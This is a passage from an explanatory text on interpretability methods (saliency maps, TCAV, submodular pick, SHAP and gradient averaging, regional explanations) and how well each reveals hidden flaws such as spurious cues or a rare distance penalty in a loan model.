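TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people without a warning. That seems slightly too harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV, which lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people might still deploy a model with that rating.

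### Why some searches succeed

The husky study and the tests by Adebayo and colleagues differ partly in how many affected images people saw. Half of the husky and wolf pictures had snow. If a fifth of horse photographs have a copyright mark, ten chosen at random will include at least one marked photograph 89% of the time. If a fault affects one image in 1,000, the chance that ten random images include an affected one is 1%.

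The fault must also be visible in a map. Snow and copyright marks occupy a definite part of the picture and look out of place to anyone who knows the task. A blurred background occupies most of the picture, and a map that highlights it doesn't show whether the model is using the blur, the colour or the objects there. A counterfactual could be clearer because it changes the picture itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept at a time and making the change large enough for people to notice. If sharpening the background alone changed the answer, the model's reliance on blur would be obvious.

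The search is much easier when the user already suspects a particular feature, because they can choose images that contain it and explain the right class. Adebayo and colleagues recommend this for visible features. The user can also edit the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, which avoids the false alarms in the saliency maps.

*UNMASK* (2026) first screens for suspect cues, such as words, without editing any text. For each cue, it takes the examples that contain the cue but don't belong to the class associated with it, and checks whether the model wrongly chooses that class more often for them than when the cue is absent. If the difference is statistically significant, the method then tests the cue with edited texts.

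The screening has the fewest counterexamples to compare when a cue is almost perfectly tied to one class. Out of 1,000 newsgroup posts, for example, only about two would be about Christianity and contain "Posting", too few for a reliable comparison.

### Choosing which explanations to read

Since people have time for only a few explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a varied set, using a procedure they call submodular pick. It starts by computing an explanation for every available input. It then gives each feature an importance:

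importance of feature j = √(sum of the sizes of j's relevance scores over all the explanations)

The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. The program repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most, until it has as many as the user is willing to read. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the newsgroup tests, people chose the better classifier more often with these explanations than with randomly chosen ones.

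For the loan model, the procedure could be very effective. Suppose we have the gradients for 1,000 applicants, one of whom has A's finances but lives at distance 0.95. That applicant's gradient is (2, −1, −10), and everyone else's has a zero for distance. The remote applicant's explanation is the only one that covers all three features, so the program picks it first. Ten randomly chosen explanations would include it only 1% of the time. But if none of the 1,000 applicants lives beyond 0.9, the program has no such explanation to pick.

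Coverage also does not account for whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. In the mutation study by Baehrens and colleagues, the effect of epoxides was reversed in steroids. Once the program has picked a non-steroid with an epoxide, a steroid with one adds no coverage for epoxides, so the reader may never see the exception. Ribeiro and colleagues did not finish the procedure for images, because a super-pixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

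### Averaging SHAP values

Another way to summarise many explanations is to average the absolute values of each feature's relevance scores. Without absolute values, positive and negative scores can cancel out. For example, if the model is linear and the baseline is the average applicant, above-average incomes get positive scores and below-average incomes get negative ones, so the average over all applicants is zero however strongly income affects the prediction. Practitioners average the absolute SHAP values and often discard the features with the smallest averages.

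A rule that affects few people can still be missed in an average. If one applicant in 10,000 lives at distance 1 and the rest live within 0.9, distance has a SHAP value of about −1 for the remote applicant and 0.0001 for the others. The average absolute value is 0.0002, so distance looks irrelevant, although it lowers one applicant's score by a full point.

A feature can even have a SHAP value of exactly zero for everybody in the data while the model still depends on it, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their example uses data on a ring, but a small table can show the same effect. Suppose another lender gives these scores:

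| | Few years in work | Some years | Many years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 2 | (3) | (5) |
| Medium savings | 3 | 2 | (0) |
| High savings | (4) | (1) | 1 |

The customers are divided equally among the four combinations without brackets, and nobody has the bracketed ones. Savings affect the score, since among people with few years in work, those with medium savings score 3 and those with low savings score 2.

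A customer with low savings and few years in work has a score of 2, which is also the average score over all customers. If we fix low savings and draw the years from the data, half of the draws are "few", a quarter "some" and a quarter "many", so the average score is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3. Adding savings first therefore contributes +1. If we fix few years and draw the savings instead, the average is ¼ × 2 + ½ × 3 + ¼ × 4 = 3. The actual score is 2, so adding savings second contributes −1. The SHAP value of savings is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The same calculation gives zero for the other three kinds of customer.

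The cancellation depends on the scores in brackets, which SHAP uses even though no customer has those combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore explain those combinations too. For low savings and many years, the SHAP value of savings is 2.25, which shows that the model depends on savings. They also prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features take separately, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations, so the feature is safe to discard.

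In practice, a user can shuffle each column of the data table independently before running the usual SHAP software. This produces all kinds of mixtures. If the model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and the average size of a feature's SHAP values on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with

mean squared error < d² × ε

where d is the number of features. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its estimates are far from the true Shapley values.

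The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With 20 features, ensuring a typical error below 0.1 requires an average SHAP value of at most 0.000025, and many users would discard features with much higher values. The error is also averaged over shuffled rows, so it could be much larger for real applicants if they resemble only a small share of those rows. A feature that matters only for impossible combinations of values will also appear important. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, but they want people who already use it this way to do so soundly.

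Shuffling only rearranges existing distances, so it can't reveal the loan model's penalty if nobody in the table lives beyond 0.9. If somebody does live beyond 0.9, discarding distance may change the model's decision for that person while barely changing the average error.

### Averaging gradient products

Gradients need a different summary, the average gradient outer product, which multiplies every pair of slopes in each person's gradient and averages each product over the data. For applicant A, the product for income and debt is 2 × (−1) = −2, and the product for income with itself is 2 × 2 = 4. A feature's product with itself is a squared slope, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel when these products are averaged.

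Squaring also gives more weight to rare, steep slopes. Suppose every applicant's finances are on the sloping part of the loan model, and one applicant in 10,000 lives beyond 0.9. The average sizes of the slopes are 2 for income, 1 for debt and 0.001 for distance. The average squares are 4, 1 and 0.01, and their square roots are 2, 1 and 0.1. Distance still ranks last, but its value is 100 times larger than in the average of sizes.

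*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) uses the average squared gradients as a single saliency map for a whole set of images. In one test, a four-pixel shape determined the class of 8-by-8-pixel images. The table shows how well each map overlapped with the shape.

| Task | One averaged map | Integrated gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape in a fixed place, added to the background | 0.235 | 0.218 | 0.059 |
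| Shape in a fixed place, multiplied by the background | 0.337 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Shape in a random place and orientation | 0.080 | 0.540 | 0.061 |

Averaging helped when the shape stayed in one place, especially when the background made individual gradients noisy. When the shape moved, the averaged map was little better than a random one. So a developer could use this method to look for a hospital tag that is always in the same corner, but not for one that moves. On realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects, the averaged map scored 0.149, compared with 0.130 for a random map, and its brightest pixel never landed on a relevant object.

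Katakam also tried multiplying each image's own gradient by the square root of the averaged map. This suppresses pixels that rarely matter and raised the overlap in the first task to 0.314. It would also suppress a fault that appears in an unusual place, which is a disadvantage when searching for unknown flaws.

### Dividing the inputs into regions

Averages hide less if they cover only people whom the model treats alike. Amoukou and Brunel look for such groups by measuring how much each feature improves each prediction. They train one model with all the features and another without feature j, then compute for each person

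gain from j = accuracy of the prediction with j − accuracy of the prediction without j

Each person then has a list of gains, one per feature. The program groups people with similar lists and assigns a new person to the group whose members are closest in their original features. The explanation is the group's average gain from each feature.

This can fix a fault in both SHAP and LIME, which can credit an existing customer's savings when only the lender's formula for new customers uses savings. If existing customers form their own region, leaving out savings doesn't make predictions for them worse, so savings get a gain of about zero.

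A regional explanation describes what helps to predict recorded outcomes, which can differ from what the original model uses. As in removal tests with retraining, a feature that duplicates another can appear useless even if the lender's model relies on it. If the distance penalty is a mistake unrelated to repayment, a model trained without distance might predict remote applicants better, and the gain from distance would be negative. That would be a valuable warning, but the lender would need enough remote applicants with known outcomes to form a region. If they are placed in a large group with other applicants, the group's average hides their losses.
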